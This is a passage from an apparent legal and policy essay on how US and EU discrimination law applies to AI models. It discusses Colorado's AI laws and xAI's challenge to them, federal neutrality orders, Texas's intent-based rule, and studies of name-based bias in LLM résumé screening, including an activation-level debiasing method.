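Article 4a creates an exception to data protection law but not to the equality directives. Suppose groups A and B are ethnic groups, and an employer lawfully uses ethnicity data to discover that its model selects B at half of A's rate. If the employer responds by setting cutoffs of 55% for A and 35% for B, a rejected applicant from A can still claim direct discrimination. The employer cannot rely on the AI Act's permission to process data for "bias correction", because that permission does not extend to preferring one group over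 another.

Separate cutoffs would also be difficult to justify under Article 4a. The employer would need to know every new applicant's ethnicity when deciding, for as long as it used the model. It would struggle to show that this was strictly necessary if another correction method needed the data only during training or testing.

The alternative hiring model, which finds the same 160 qualified people with a smaller gap, fits the rules on positive action and sensitive data better. The developer can use past applicants' ethnicity to compare the two models and then delete that data. The alternative model scores everyone by the same criteria and is not designed to prefer anyone over a better-qualified person. With a fairness constraint, the developer can also limit the use of ethnicity to training, but the employer would still have to show that the constraint corrected a bias and did not merely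 impose equal rates.

Article 4a creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk. Equality law may still require a company to do so in practice, as the Breeze decision suggests. A dating app in that position can now rely on Article 4a to compare the results for dark-skinned and light-skinned users, if less sensitive data would not be enough.

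## Laws that require or forbid particular values in AI models

Discrimination law usually applies to the decisions people make with a model and leaves developers free to train it as they like. Since 2024, some American governments have tried to regulate the models themselves. Colorado required developers to guard against discriminatory results, and the federal government joined a lawsuit that accused the state of forcing its ideology into AI. The White House also required the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

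### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It applied to AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in, decisions about jobs, education, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. It defined algorithmic discrimination as an "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected attribute. The attributes included some that Title VII does not list, such as veteran status and limited proficiency in English.

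Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A developer's duty covered only the "intended and contracted uses" of its system. Developers had to document how they had checked their training data for bias and what they had done about any risks. They also had to warn the state's attorney general if they learned that their system had probably discriminated. Deployers had to adopt a risk-management policy and assess the system's impact. A company that met these requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Each violation could cost $20,000.

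The definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded systems used solely to test for discrimination and those used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

Polis signed the bill with reservations, saying that discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct, while this one regulated results regardless of intent. But disparate impact, which doesn't require intent, has been part of federal employment law since *Griggs* in 1971. The legislature later postponed the law's effective date from February to June 2026.

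### Training choices as protected speech

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) made six constitutional claims. The claim with the widest consequences for developers is that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects the choices they make in training.

Developers decide which texts a model learns from, which answers count as ideal and how human raters should rank its responses. In a simplified example from the complaint, a model associates Nikola Jokić with basketball at a strength of 0.6 and Shai Gilgeous-Alexander at 0.3, so it names Jokić as the best player. A developer from Oklahoma City, where Gilgeous-Alexander plays, could train the model on selected data until Gilgeous-Alexander's figure reached 0.9 and the model named him instead.

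xAI compares such choices to designing a video game or curating a social media feed, which the Supreme Court treated as speech in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It argues that Colorado was making developers change their message to suit the state's views on fairness, and that the law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny. In its view the law would fail, because existing statutes already prohibit intentional discrimination without restricting speech.

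The argument is more persuasive for an essay that Grok writes than for a score it gives a CV. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring regulates conduct, even though it also forces an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". Ranking applicants with Grok is likewise part of hiring, and Colorado's law applied to Grok's output only when someone used it as a basis for decisions such as hiring. xAI answers that the law also reached trivial uses, such as making a spreadsheet of job applicants' grades. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, although reasonable care would require very little when there is hardly any risk.

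*Moody* also offers less support than the complaint suggests. The Court said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company expresses anything when it leaves a decision to an AI tool. A model that reproduces supervisors' ratings may reveal little about its developer's opinions.

xAI presents laws against intentional discrimination as a legitimate alternative to Colorado's law, so it must accept that some training choices, such as a decision to score women lower, lose their protection as speech when they lead to discriminatory decisions. The remaining dispute is whether a state may also act against unintended disparities, which is mainly a question about disparate impact, not speech.

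The complaint also overstates how much xAI would have had to change. It says every way of meeting the duty involves altering the training data, the model's architecture or its fine-tuning, but then mentions changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each query. xAI could also have restricted what it sold Grok for. Its consumer terms already prohibit high-stakes automated decisions about matters such as credit, jobs and housing, but its business terms do not. The duty covered only intended and contracted uses, so a similar ban for businesses could have removed much of it without retraining, though xAI would have lost customers.

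A separate claim is that the law's disclosure requirements are compelled speech. Courts have disagreed about comparable rules for social networks. In August 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed a challenge by X, Musk's social network, to a New York law requiring such companies to disclose how they monitor hate speech and disinformation. The judge considered the required information factual and uncontroversial (Stempel, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X challenging New York hate speech law*). In 2024 a federal appeals court had sided with X against parts of a similar California law. A developer's account of how it tested a model seems more factual than a social network's statement of what it considers hateful.

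### Compelled and authorised discrimination

The federal government joined the case on 24 April 2026. The Justice Department (2026) said it was relying on the equal protection guarantee, not on free speech. It alleged that Colorado compelled discrimination by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, and authorised it by exempting efforts to increase diversity.

The claim about compelled discrimination has four steps:

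1. The duty of care covers disparities that nobody intended.
2. Companies can remove those disparities only by adjusting their systems according to race, sex and other protected attributes.
3. When a decision is zero-sum, an adjustment that helps one group harms members of another.
4. Colorado therefore forces private companies to discriminate, which a state may not do unless it can satisfy strict scrutiny.

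This argument resembles the general one against disparate impact that the Office of Legal Counsel made two months later, but it has to fit the words of a particular statute.

Colorado's duty covered unintended disparities, but only "unlawful" ones. Title VII permits a disparity that an employer can justify, so the hiring model's ratio of 0.5 would not be algorithmic discrimination if the model is job-related and no equally good alternative exists. The federal Executive Order 14365 omits "unlawful" when it quotes the definition, which makes the law sound as if it prohibited every difference between groups. xAI similarly describes the law as targeting "raw statistical imbalances". "Unlawful" more naturally applies to both "differential treatment" and "impact", though one could argue that it applies only to the former.

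The Justice Department's stronger argument is that the law required companies to act before anyone knew which disparities were unlawful. In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *xAI v. Weiser*, the department said that deployers must take corrective action "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". It argued that they would therefore adjust their systems to eliminate disparities, and that "demographic calibration" would become the standard for compliance. A cautious company might well do this. But the statute required reasonable care, not equal results, so a company that had tested its model, corrected the faults it found and disclosed the remaining risks could have complied even if a disparity remained. Nobody can check how companies would have responded, because the law never took effect.

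The claim that only demographic adjustments can remove a disparity is the weakest step, because it rests on confusing finding a disparity with correcting it. An audit (design 2) needs data on race or sex but doesn't change anyone's score, and Colorado expressly exempted self-testing. The developer can then collect more records from an underrepresented group, which is one form of design 3, or replace a biased target with a better one that makes no reference to race (design 4), as in the medical example that Kim discusses. The Justice Department's description fits the version of design 3 that weights records by group, and fits a penalty on the gap between groups even better, but Colorado required neither.

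Someone who considers any racial motive discriminatory would object that a developer may choose even a neutral target because of its racial effects. The claim then depends on whether a racial purpose makes a neutral choice discriminatory, an unsettled question that the Montgomery County case may clarify, and not on anything specific to Colorado's law.

The point about zero-sum decisions is correct for the 200 interview places, because group A gets 15 fewer interviews if the employer switches to the alternative model. Whether this wrongs those 15 applicants depends on whether they had any right to the original model's results, which Bent and Kim dispute. Other decisions that the law covered are not zero-sum. For example, a lender that improves its predictions for one group can approve more of that group's applicants without refusing anyone else.

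The claim about authorised discrimination was stronger. If the employer advertises more widely and attracts another 100 applicants from group B, it expands the applicant pool, and few people would call that discrimination. Lowering B's cutoff would change only who gets an interview, not who is in the pool, so the exemption probably did not cover it. But a lender that approves more borrowers from one race does expand its customer pool. xAI reads the exemption even more broadly, as protecting any model whose sole purpose is to increase diversity.

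Colorado could have answered that the exemption limited only the state law's own definition and left Title VII and other federal laws in force, so racial cutoffs in hiring would have remained illegal. But the state law would still have lifted a burden from companies that pursued racial diversity while keeping it on others. If a court treated this as a racial classification, the state would have needed strong evidence of specific past discrimination, and the legislature had recorded no findings. Even if the state lost on this point, a court might have struck out only the exemption and left the rest of the law in force.

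### The replacement law

No court has ruled on these arguments. On 27 April 2026, at the parties' request, a magistrate judge suspended the case and temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing the law. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that Senate Bill 26-189 repealed and replaced the law on 14 May, and that the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

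The new law drops the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as a working group convened by Polis had proposed in March. This also removes the exemption for diversity. The law still focuses on important decisions about people but relies mainly on information and review. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that it covers technology whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result, even if a person makes the final choice.

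Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, its known limitations and the kinds of data they trained it on. Deployers must notify people that they use the system. After an adverse decision, deployers have 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the system's role, according to 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. The person affected can ask for a meaningful human review and for the correction of inaccurate data. They cannot ask for corrections to predictions or scores, so a rejected applicant could have a wrong employment date fixed but could not demand a change to the model's 43% score.

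The law still gives developers a reason to examine results. 葉 reports that developers and deployers share liability according to fault when someone sues over an automated decision under the state's discrimination laws. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended and the system materially influenced the decision. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) described a similar rule in the draft that Polis had released, which would make a deployer that modified or misused a tool liable instead of the developer. If an employer bought the hiring model to choose interviewees but used it to choose whom to dismiss, the developer would have a good defence. If the employer used it as advertised, the developer could have to pay for part of the harm.

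Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement. The attorney general published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on them on 26 October. He has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this statement does not bind the attorney general and asks for a delay of at least twelve months.

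The court's order may still delay enforcement. The order, which also covers the replacement law, gives xAI 28 days after the adoption of final rules to request an injunction. The attorney general may not act on any violation that occurs before the fifteenth day after the court rules on that request, and the wording does not limit this protection to xAI. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, last updated on 16 November, showed neither a request nor a ruling.

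xAI may now have much less to challenge. The duty and the exemption at the centre of both equal protection claims no longer exist. Its objection to compelled disclosure could survive, because the new law still requires developers to describe their systems.

### Federal rules on neutrality

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids a model to manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

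The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, America's founders and Vikings. xAI cites the same example, Google's Gemini, which also drew German soldiers of the 1940s as people of various ethnicities. Gemini made these factual errors because Google had tried to make the people in its images more diverse.

In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts for language models. They must also obtain basic documents from the vendor, such as its acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and a way for users to report bad answers. They should avoid demanding a model's weights, the internal settings that training produces. The guidance sets no minimum score on a test of political bias, so in practice it mostly requires vendors to be transparent.

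A government has more freedom when it buys a product than when it regulates one. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), which xAI cites against Colorado, the Supreme Court struck down a funding condition that dictated what recipients had to say outside the funded programme. A company that sells one model to everybody could argue that a neutrality clause in a federal contract likewise dictates what it says outside the contract. The argument is weaker if the company can supply a separate version to the government.

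Executive Order 14365, also from December 2025, targets state laws. It names Colorado's 2024 law, suggesting it might force models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when state laws that require changes to truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the plan relies on courts, Congress and pressure through federal funding.

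The phrase "false results" fits the hiring model poorly. The alternative model makes 140 mistakes, the same number as the original, so its results are no more false. Using separate cutoffs to equalize selection rates would raise the number of mistakes to 146 but would not change any scores. This correction most clearly breaks discrimination law, yet it leaves the model's predictions as accurate as before. The objection about falsehood applies better to a fairness penalty that distorts the predictions, or to a chatbot that misstates a fact.

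On 1 July 2026, the FTC published a proposed policy statement warning that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws such as Colorado's risk deceiving consumers (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). The Colorado law it named had already been repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) explains that the legal risk comes from failing to disclose the changes. A developer could apparently satisfy both the FTC and the state by adjusting its model and telling customers about the changes.

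The proposal assumes that consumers expect the most accurate answer possible because companies advertise their models as helpful. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. He also relies on *Brown* and *Moody*, the cases xAI uses against Colorado. If the Constitution protects a developer's training choices as speech from regulation by Colorado, it also protects them from regulation by the FTC. The FTC would have a stronger case against a company that advertised a model as politically neutral while secretly training it to favour one party, because the Constitution does not protect false advertising.

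### Whether neutrality is a choice of values

Critics say that a government that demands neutrality must decide what counts as neutral, and so imposes its own values. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth". Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) presents the FTC's proposal as political control under the name of consumer protection. The text of Executive Order 14319 partly supports these critics. DEI is the only political programme it names as an example of dogma, and its description of DEI combines racial discrimination, which is illegal, with ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which researchers study and debate.

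xAI's own complaint also supports the critics. It says that Grok answers only to evidence and reason, but also that Grok's design reflects the company's "hierarchy of values and its viewpoint-driven philosophy". It needs the second statement for its free-speech claim, because a model that expressed no viewpoint would have little speech to protect. Even in the basketball example, the model that nobody had steered was not neutral. It preferred Jokić because more of its training text connected him with the sport, which is a fact about what people write and not about who plays best.

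Defenders of neutrality can reply that people with very different politics value accuracy, and that some questions have correct answers. A picture of an eighteenth-century pope as a woman is inaccurate whatever one thinks about diversity. A neutrality rule can also govern procedure without choosing between positions, for instance by requiring a model to present the main positions on a disputed question and its developer to disclose any judgments built into it. On this view, Colorado's 2024 law was different because it favoured one social goal by name.

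The defence works well for clear factual errors and for disclosure, but many disputes are harder to settle. xAI reports a test in which several models were asked whether a user should walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to get petrol for their car. Every model except Grok answered "Walk", which the complaint attributes to "some form of eco-bias". A simpler explanation is that the models overlooked the need to bring the car. An official enforcing neutrality could also mistake this kind of reasoning error for ideology.

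Neutrality is even less clear as a rule for models that select people. The original hiring model has the same predictive value in both groups but misses more of the qualified people in group B, so someone has to decide which comparison matters. Requiring neutrality therefore involves a choice of values, though that alone does not make the requirement unreasonable. The risk of political control is much greater when officials judge the content of disputed answers than when they require companies to disclose their own judgments.

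### The Texas law

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. Under the act, disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent.

| | Colorado, 2024 law | Colorado, 2026 law | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended disparities | Reasonable care to prevent unlawful ones | No separate duty; state discrimination law applies | Not a violation by themselves |
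| Efforts to increase diversity | Exempt if they expand a pool | No special exemption | No special exemption |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Status | Repealed before it took effect | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In force |

A Texas developer that learns its hiring model has a ratio of 0.5 and does nothing would not violate this law unless it kept the model in order to exclude group B. An employer using the model could still lose a disparate impact case under Title VII, which no state can repeal. The Texas rule is easier to follow than a duty of reasonable care, and a developer need not collect data on race to comply. But applicants in group B lose the same number of interviews whether or not anyone intended it, and the law gives nobody a reason to look for the cause.

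The Texas law may also make correcting a disparity riskier than leaving it alone. Suppose the developer adds a penalty on the racial gap and group A loses 30 interviews. The penalty is written evidence that the developer meant to change the racial results. It is unclear whether this is an intent to discriminate "unlawfully", because the federal dispute about racial purposes is unresolved, but a developer that ignored the gap would not face the question. When the Texas attorney general investigates a complaint, he can demand a description of the training data and of the measures the developer used to evaluate the system. Under an intent-only law, a design memo that sets a target ratio could matter more than the ratio the model produces.

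## Language models trained on written principles

Developers train general-purpose language models partly on written principles, such as an instruction to treat people fairly, and employers use these models to read CVs. In several tests since 2023, models have favoured Black or female applicants over otherwise identical white or male ones, apparently without anyone intending it. US law is unsettled on such preferences, while EU law would probably treat them as direct discrimination.

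### What a sentence leaves open

Unlike a fairness constraint, a written principle does not define a gap between groups or have a weight, λ, that the developer sets. Suppose a developer trains a model on the principle "treat groups fairly", using another AI model to compare answers. Of two answers assessing the CV of a woman who took a three-year career break, one marks her down for the break and the other disregards it. The AI rater could choose the first because it applies the same standard to men and women, or the second because more women than men take such breaks. Training then reinforces that choice, but the written principle does not record it.

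Checking for equal selection rates also requires a set of applicants to count. This kind of training has no fixed pool of applicants and no single decision, because the conversations may cover recipes, homework and immigration policy as well as jobs. A habit that training rewards in those conversations may carry over to hiring, a use the developer may hardly have considered.

The missing weight also makes it harder to identify who lost out. Bent would identify them by switching off a fairness constraint and running the program again on the same applicants. Removing one sentence from a language model's training would mean repeating much of that training, and the new model would probably differ in other ways too. Most experiments in this area instead change the name on a CV and submit it to the same model again, which is far easier.

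### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI trains its models to follow a public document, the *Model Spec* (2025). The October 2025 version says that the assistant "should treat all demographics equally, but can celebrate or discuss differences". This sentence appears among examples about users who are proud of their background, in a section on conversational style that developers and users can override with explicit instructions. OpenAI also says that it will uphold a ban on "targeted or scaled exclusion" in every use of its models. If a user asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action, the recommended answers give no opinion or present both sides, but a developer may instruct the assistant to argue against affirmative action.

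Anthropic addresses discrimination in its rules for customers, which are separate from the constitution it uses in training. Its *Usage Policy* prohibits "discriminatory practices or behaviors" based on protected attributes such as race, religion, gender and disability. The policy classes screening and ranking job candidates as high-risk. Before an employer acts on the model's recommendation, a qualified person with the authority to change it must review it. The employer must also tell candidates that it used AI.

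None of these sentences specifies whether fairness requires equal selection rates, equal error rates or equal predictive value. They fit a ban on disparate treatment most naturally, but a rater who believed that fairness means equal results could read "equally" that way. OpenAI acknowledges, much as Anthropic does, that its production models do not yet fully reflect its published principles. *SpecEval* (2025) measures how well models adhere to their developers' rules, using other models as judges.

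OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives fairness as one reason for making a model's intended behaviour public. But a rejected applicant could use a published principle that favoured one race as evidence of discriminatory purpose, much as the Philadelphia parents used their school district's racial targets.

### Google's image generator

The difference between what a model expresses and what it decides about people is easiest to see when nobody has applied for anything, as with the pictures Google's Gemini generated in February 2024. Gemini drew popes and German soldiers of varied ethnicities, which critics of "woke AI" still cite. Google suspended the generation of pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The tuning made sense for a request such as "someone walking a dog".

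The pictures were inaccurate, but no real person lost a job or a flat because of them, so Title VII and the equality directives largely did not apply. If an employer applied the same value to CVs by telling a model to select a range of people, applicants would lose interviews because of their race or sex.

Discrimination law applies to some expression. The Fair Housing Act prohibits housing advertisements that indicate a racial preference. In *Ragin v. New York Times Co.* (1991), a federal appeals court allowed a claim to proceed that the newspaper's property advertisements had, over 20 years, shown almost no Black people as potential residents. A landlord who used an image generator that drew only white tenants could face a similar claim, so showing people of different races may reduce the legal risk. In *Feryn* (2008), the Court of Justice of the EU held that an employer discriminated directly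 by stating publicly that it would not recruit people of a certain ethnic origin, although no rejected applicant had come forward. An employer could therefore be liable if a chatbot on its careers page made a similar statement, even if the chatbot had not yet screened anyone.

Anti-discrimination law is harder to apply to advice. If a chatbot recommends that a woman ask for a lower salary than a man with the same record, she may end up with less money, but no employer has yet decided anything about her, and Title VII would not normally apply to the chatbot's developer. The EU directive on goods and services might cover a chatbot that a company offers to the public, but it excludes media content, and no leading ruling settles the question.

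### Three principles applied to CVs

Suppose an employer asks a language model to read the 1,000 applications in the hiring example and recommend whom to interview. The result depends on which of three principles the developer used in training.

The first principle is to ignore protected attributes. During training, the rater prefers assessments that would stay the same if the applicant had another name or sex. A model that learns this well complies with the US ban on disparate treatment and most of the EU ban on direct discrimination. It can still produce a disparate impact, since even a perfect model would select groups A and B at different rates in the hiring example.

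The second principle is to equalise outcomes between groups. A model that reads one CV at a time cannot calculate a selection rate, because it has no information about the other applicants or the number of interviews left. It can follow the principle only by predicting which groups usually do badly and raising their members' scores. The prediction could be wrong for a particular vacancy, for example if the model favours women for a nursing job in which men are under-represented. If the employer gives the model all the CVs together, the model can fill a quota. Both methods give some applicants a different result because of their group, which is disparate treatment in the United States. Adjusting scores may also violate section 703(l). In the EU, both methods resemble the automatic priority that the Court rejected in *Kalanke*.

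A model could pursue equal outcomes with less legal risk before anyone applies. If an employer asks for help writing a job description, the model could point out that its degree requirement excludes many capable people and has no clear connection to the work. Employers have similar freedom under *Ricci* when they design a selection process.

The third principle is to favour the disadvantaged. To follow it, an American employer would need an affirmative action plan that meets the conditions in *Weber* and *Johnson*, including a manifest imbalance in its own workforce. A preference built into a general-purpose model applies to every employer that uses the model, including those with no imbalance, and has no end date. EU law would accept such a preference at most as a tie-breaker, and only where national law permits positive action. The principle is easier to defend if "disadvantaged" means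 poor, because neither Title VII nor the four EU directives protect economic status. However, a developer who chose poverty as a substitute for race would again face the dispute over racial purposes.

| Principle | Likely effect on CV screening | US employment law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore protected attributes | The same standard for everyone, if training works | Avoids disparate treatment; disparate impact still possible | Avoids most direct discrimination; indirect discrimination still possible |
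| Equalise outcomes | A quota, or a guess about which groups need help | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination; too automatic to be positive action |
| Favour the disadvantaged | A standing preference for some groups | Unlawful without a valid affirmative action plan | Lawful at most as a tie-breaker with individual assessment |

### Tests on earlier models

In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 70 kinds of hypothetical decision, such as whether to approve a loan, varying the person's age, sex and race. The model tended to favour women and people who were not white, and to disfavour people over 60. These differences largely disappeared when the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision.

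That remedy proved fragile. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four warnings against bias on real information technology CVs, changing the names to signal race and sex. In a bare prompt, the warnings kept gaps in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and the description of its culture from its careers page. When the details were about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small, an open model, went from 2 percentage points to 11 in favour of Black applicants. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

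Asking those three models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it returned in the models tested when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every gap favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, by up to 12 points. Phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds might have explained the direction, but the gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted those phrases.

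The models' explanations did not reveal that race or sex had affected their decisions. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the signalled race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. A human reviewer who read only these explanations would probably not notice the effect, so the review that Anthropic requires is a weak safeguard unless somebody also compares results across applicants.

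### Retests in 2026

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest comparison across generations of models. It tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job applications each. The applications in a pair were identical except that one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans, and the model had to answer yes or no to offering a first interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3 points, although two of those nine results were no longer significant after correction for the number of models tested. In a similar test on sex, ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

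Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. In 36 planned comparisons, they found no difference between racial groups that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the models rated job applicants from 1 to 5, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names, a difference at the limit of what the study could distinguish from chance. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any effect of race on ranking.

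The study also raises doubts about simpler tests. The models always ranked identical applications under different names as equal, but when asked an open question about the purpose of the request, they usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias. Hiding the comparison among applications of varying quality reduced that rate to 2%. However, the prompts were minimal, so the study does not show whether adding company descriptions and strict selection rules would still produce the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found.

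*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a smaller benchmark covering four models and 7,909 decisions, found a group effect in four hiring comparisons. Names typical of white men received the lowest scores in all four. The direction of the effect matches the older results, but its size was well below the ordinary variation between repeated runs of the same request.

Models have favoured men when recommending or estimating pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same CV, but recommended lower pay for her, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar offered to him. For *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate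 was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. Part of that gap came from adjectives, which differed between the men's versions (such as "decisive") and the women's (such as "empathetic"). With identical adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it described a senior expert.

An employer that used one such model for both tasks could therefore face a claim from a man who was refused an interview and another from a woman who was offered less money. The woman's claim may be simpler, because under the Equal Pay Act of 1963 an employee who is paid less than a man for equal work does not have to prove that her employer meant to discriminate.

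Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training pushed models away from the patterns in their source texts, first towards favouring minority and female applicants and then towards neutrality. The order of these changes fits that explanation, but they did not compare the same model before and after such training. Nobody has traced a preference in these tests to a particular written principle.

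### A preference that nobody intended

A white applicant who lost an interview to such a preference would start with the *Bostock* test, which changes one thing at a time. An expert can run it by resubmitting the CV under a name associated with another race. In Gao and colleagues' data, the model with the largest racial gap, Llama 3.1 8B, gave different answers to the two applications in about 15% of pairs. It chose only the application with the Black name in 2,183 pairs and only the one with the white name in 1,460. A single changed answer is therefore weak proof, because two names of the same race might also get different answers. The applicant needs many trials with many names to show that race made the difference.

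Intent is the harder problem. The Supreme Court stated in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) that proof of discriminatory motive is critical in a disparate treatment case, though a court can sometimes infer it from the difference in treatment. Some judges have accepted less than a conscious motive. In *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), a federal appeals court held that Title VII covers evaluations that rest on unthinking racial stereotypes. A language model whose output changes with a person's name is similar in some ways, but a human manager made the evaluations in *Thomas*.

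Several people could supply the missing intent, and each presents a difficulty:

- The developer's staff wrote the principles. If they told the model to ignore race, their purpose was the opposite of the result.
- The people who rated answers during training may have had preferences of their own, but they were not evaluating this employer's applicants and did not act on its behalf.
- The software company that built the screening tool wrote the prompt. It may be the employer's agent, as the judge in the Workday case held, but a description of company culture is not an instruction to prefer anyone.
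- The employer chose the tool, usually without knowing how it treats names.

In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about discrimination against a military reservist, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when an unbiased manager acts on a biased supervisor's report. That rule depended on the supervisor's hostile motive, so it does not obviously extend to a report from a model.

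The employer's legal position becomes much worse once it learns of the model's racial preference. It might cite *Feeney*, where the state knew that its veterans' preference would exclude women but did not adopt it for that reason. But that rule was neutral as to sex, whereas a model that changes its answer when only the signalled race changes applies a different standard to different races. *Manhart* is a closer precedent, because the employer there used sex openly and its lack of hostility was no defence. An employer that knowingly keeps such a model would probably be liable for disparate treatment, but whether it is liable before it knows is an open question.

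White or male applicants could also claim disparate impact, but that rule may miss this kind of preference. Suppose a language model would select 25% of group A and 12.5% of group B on their records alone, but a preference for B raises B's rate by 12 percentage points, to 24.5%. The number of interviews is not limited, so A's rate stays at 25%. An audit like the one New York City requires would report a ratio of 0.98, almost parity, even though the model selected 48 of B's 400 applicants because of their group. To detect the preference, the employer has to test whether changing the name on a CV changes the model's decision, as well as compare group totals.

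The claim would be simpler in an EU country, where direct discrimination requires no intent. A convincing set of paired tests should be enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer. The employer could hardly defend an accidental preference as positive action, since it never adopted a measure, identified a disadvantage or provided for individual assessment. An instruction in the prompt to ignore race would help an American employer show good faith, but it would not excuse direct discrimination in the EU.

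### Removing race from a model's internal activity

Since warnings in the prompt were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks also changed the models themselves. As a language model reads a CV, each layer turns every fragment of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Some combinations of these numbers tend to rise or fall with a concept such as race. The researchers found and neutralised those combinations in four steps:

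1. They ran the model on artificial descriptions of people whose race or sex was known, and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, and rescaled the result, to obtain a direction that separates the groups.
3. They calculated the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model read a real CV, they moved its activations to the midpoint.

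The last step is a short formula, applied at every layer and every fragment of text:

new activations = old activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction.

Suppose CVs with typically white names have an average position of 6 along one direction, and those with typically Black names have an average of 2. Applicants at 5.5 and 2.5 would both move to the midpoint, 4, and everything unrelated to that direction would stay the same.

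The method reduced the gaps in interview rates in four open models to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the CVs omitted names but mentioned a connection with a historically Black university, such as Howard or Morehouse, or with Georgetown or Emory. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method requires access to the model's activations, so an employer that can use a model only through its developer's online service cannot apply it.

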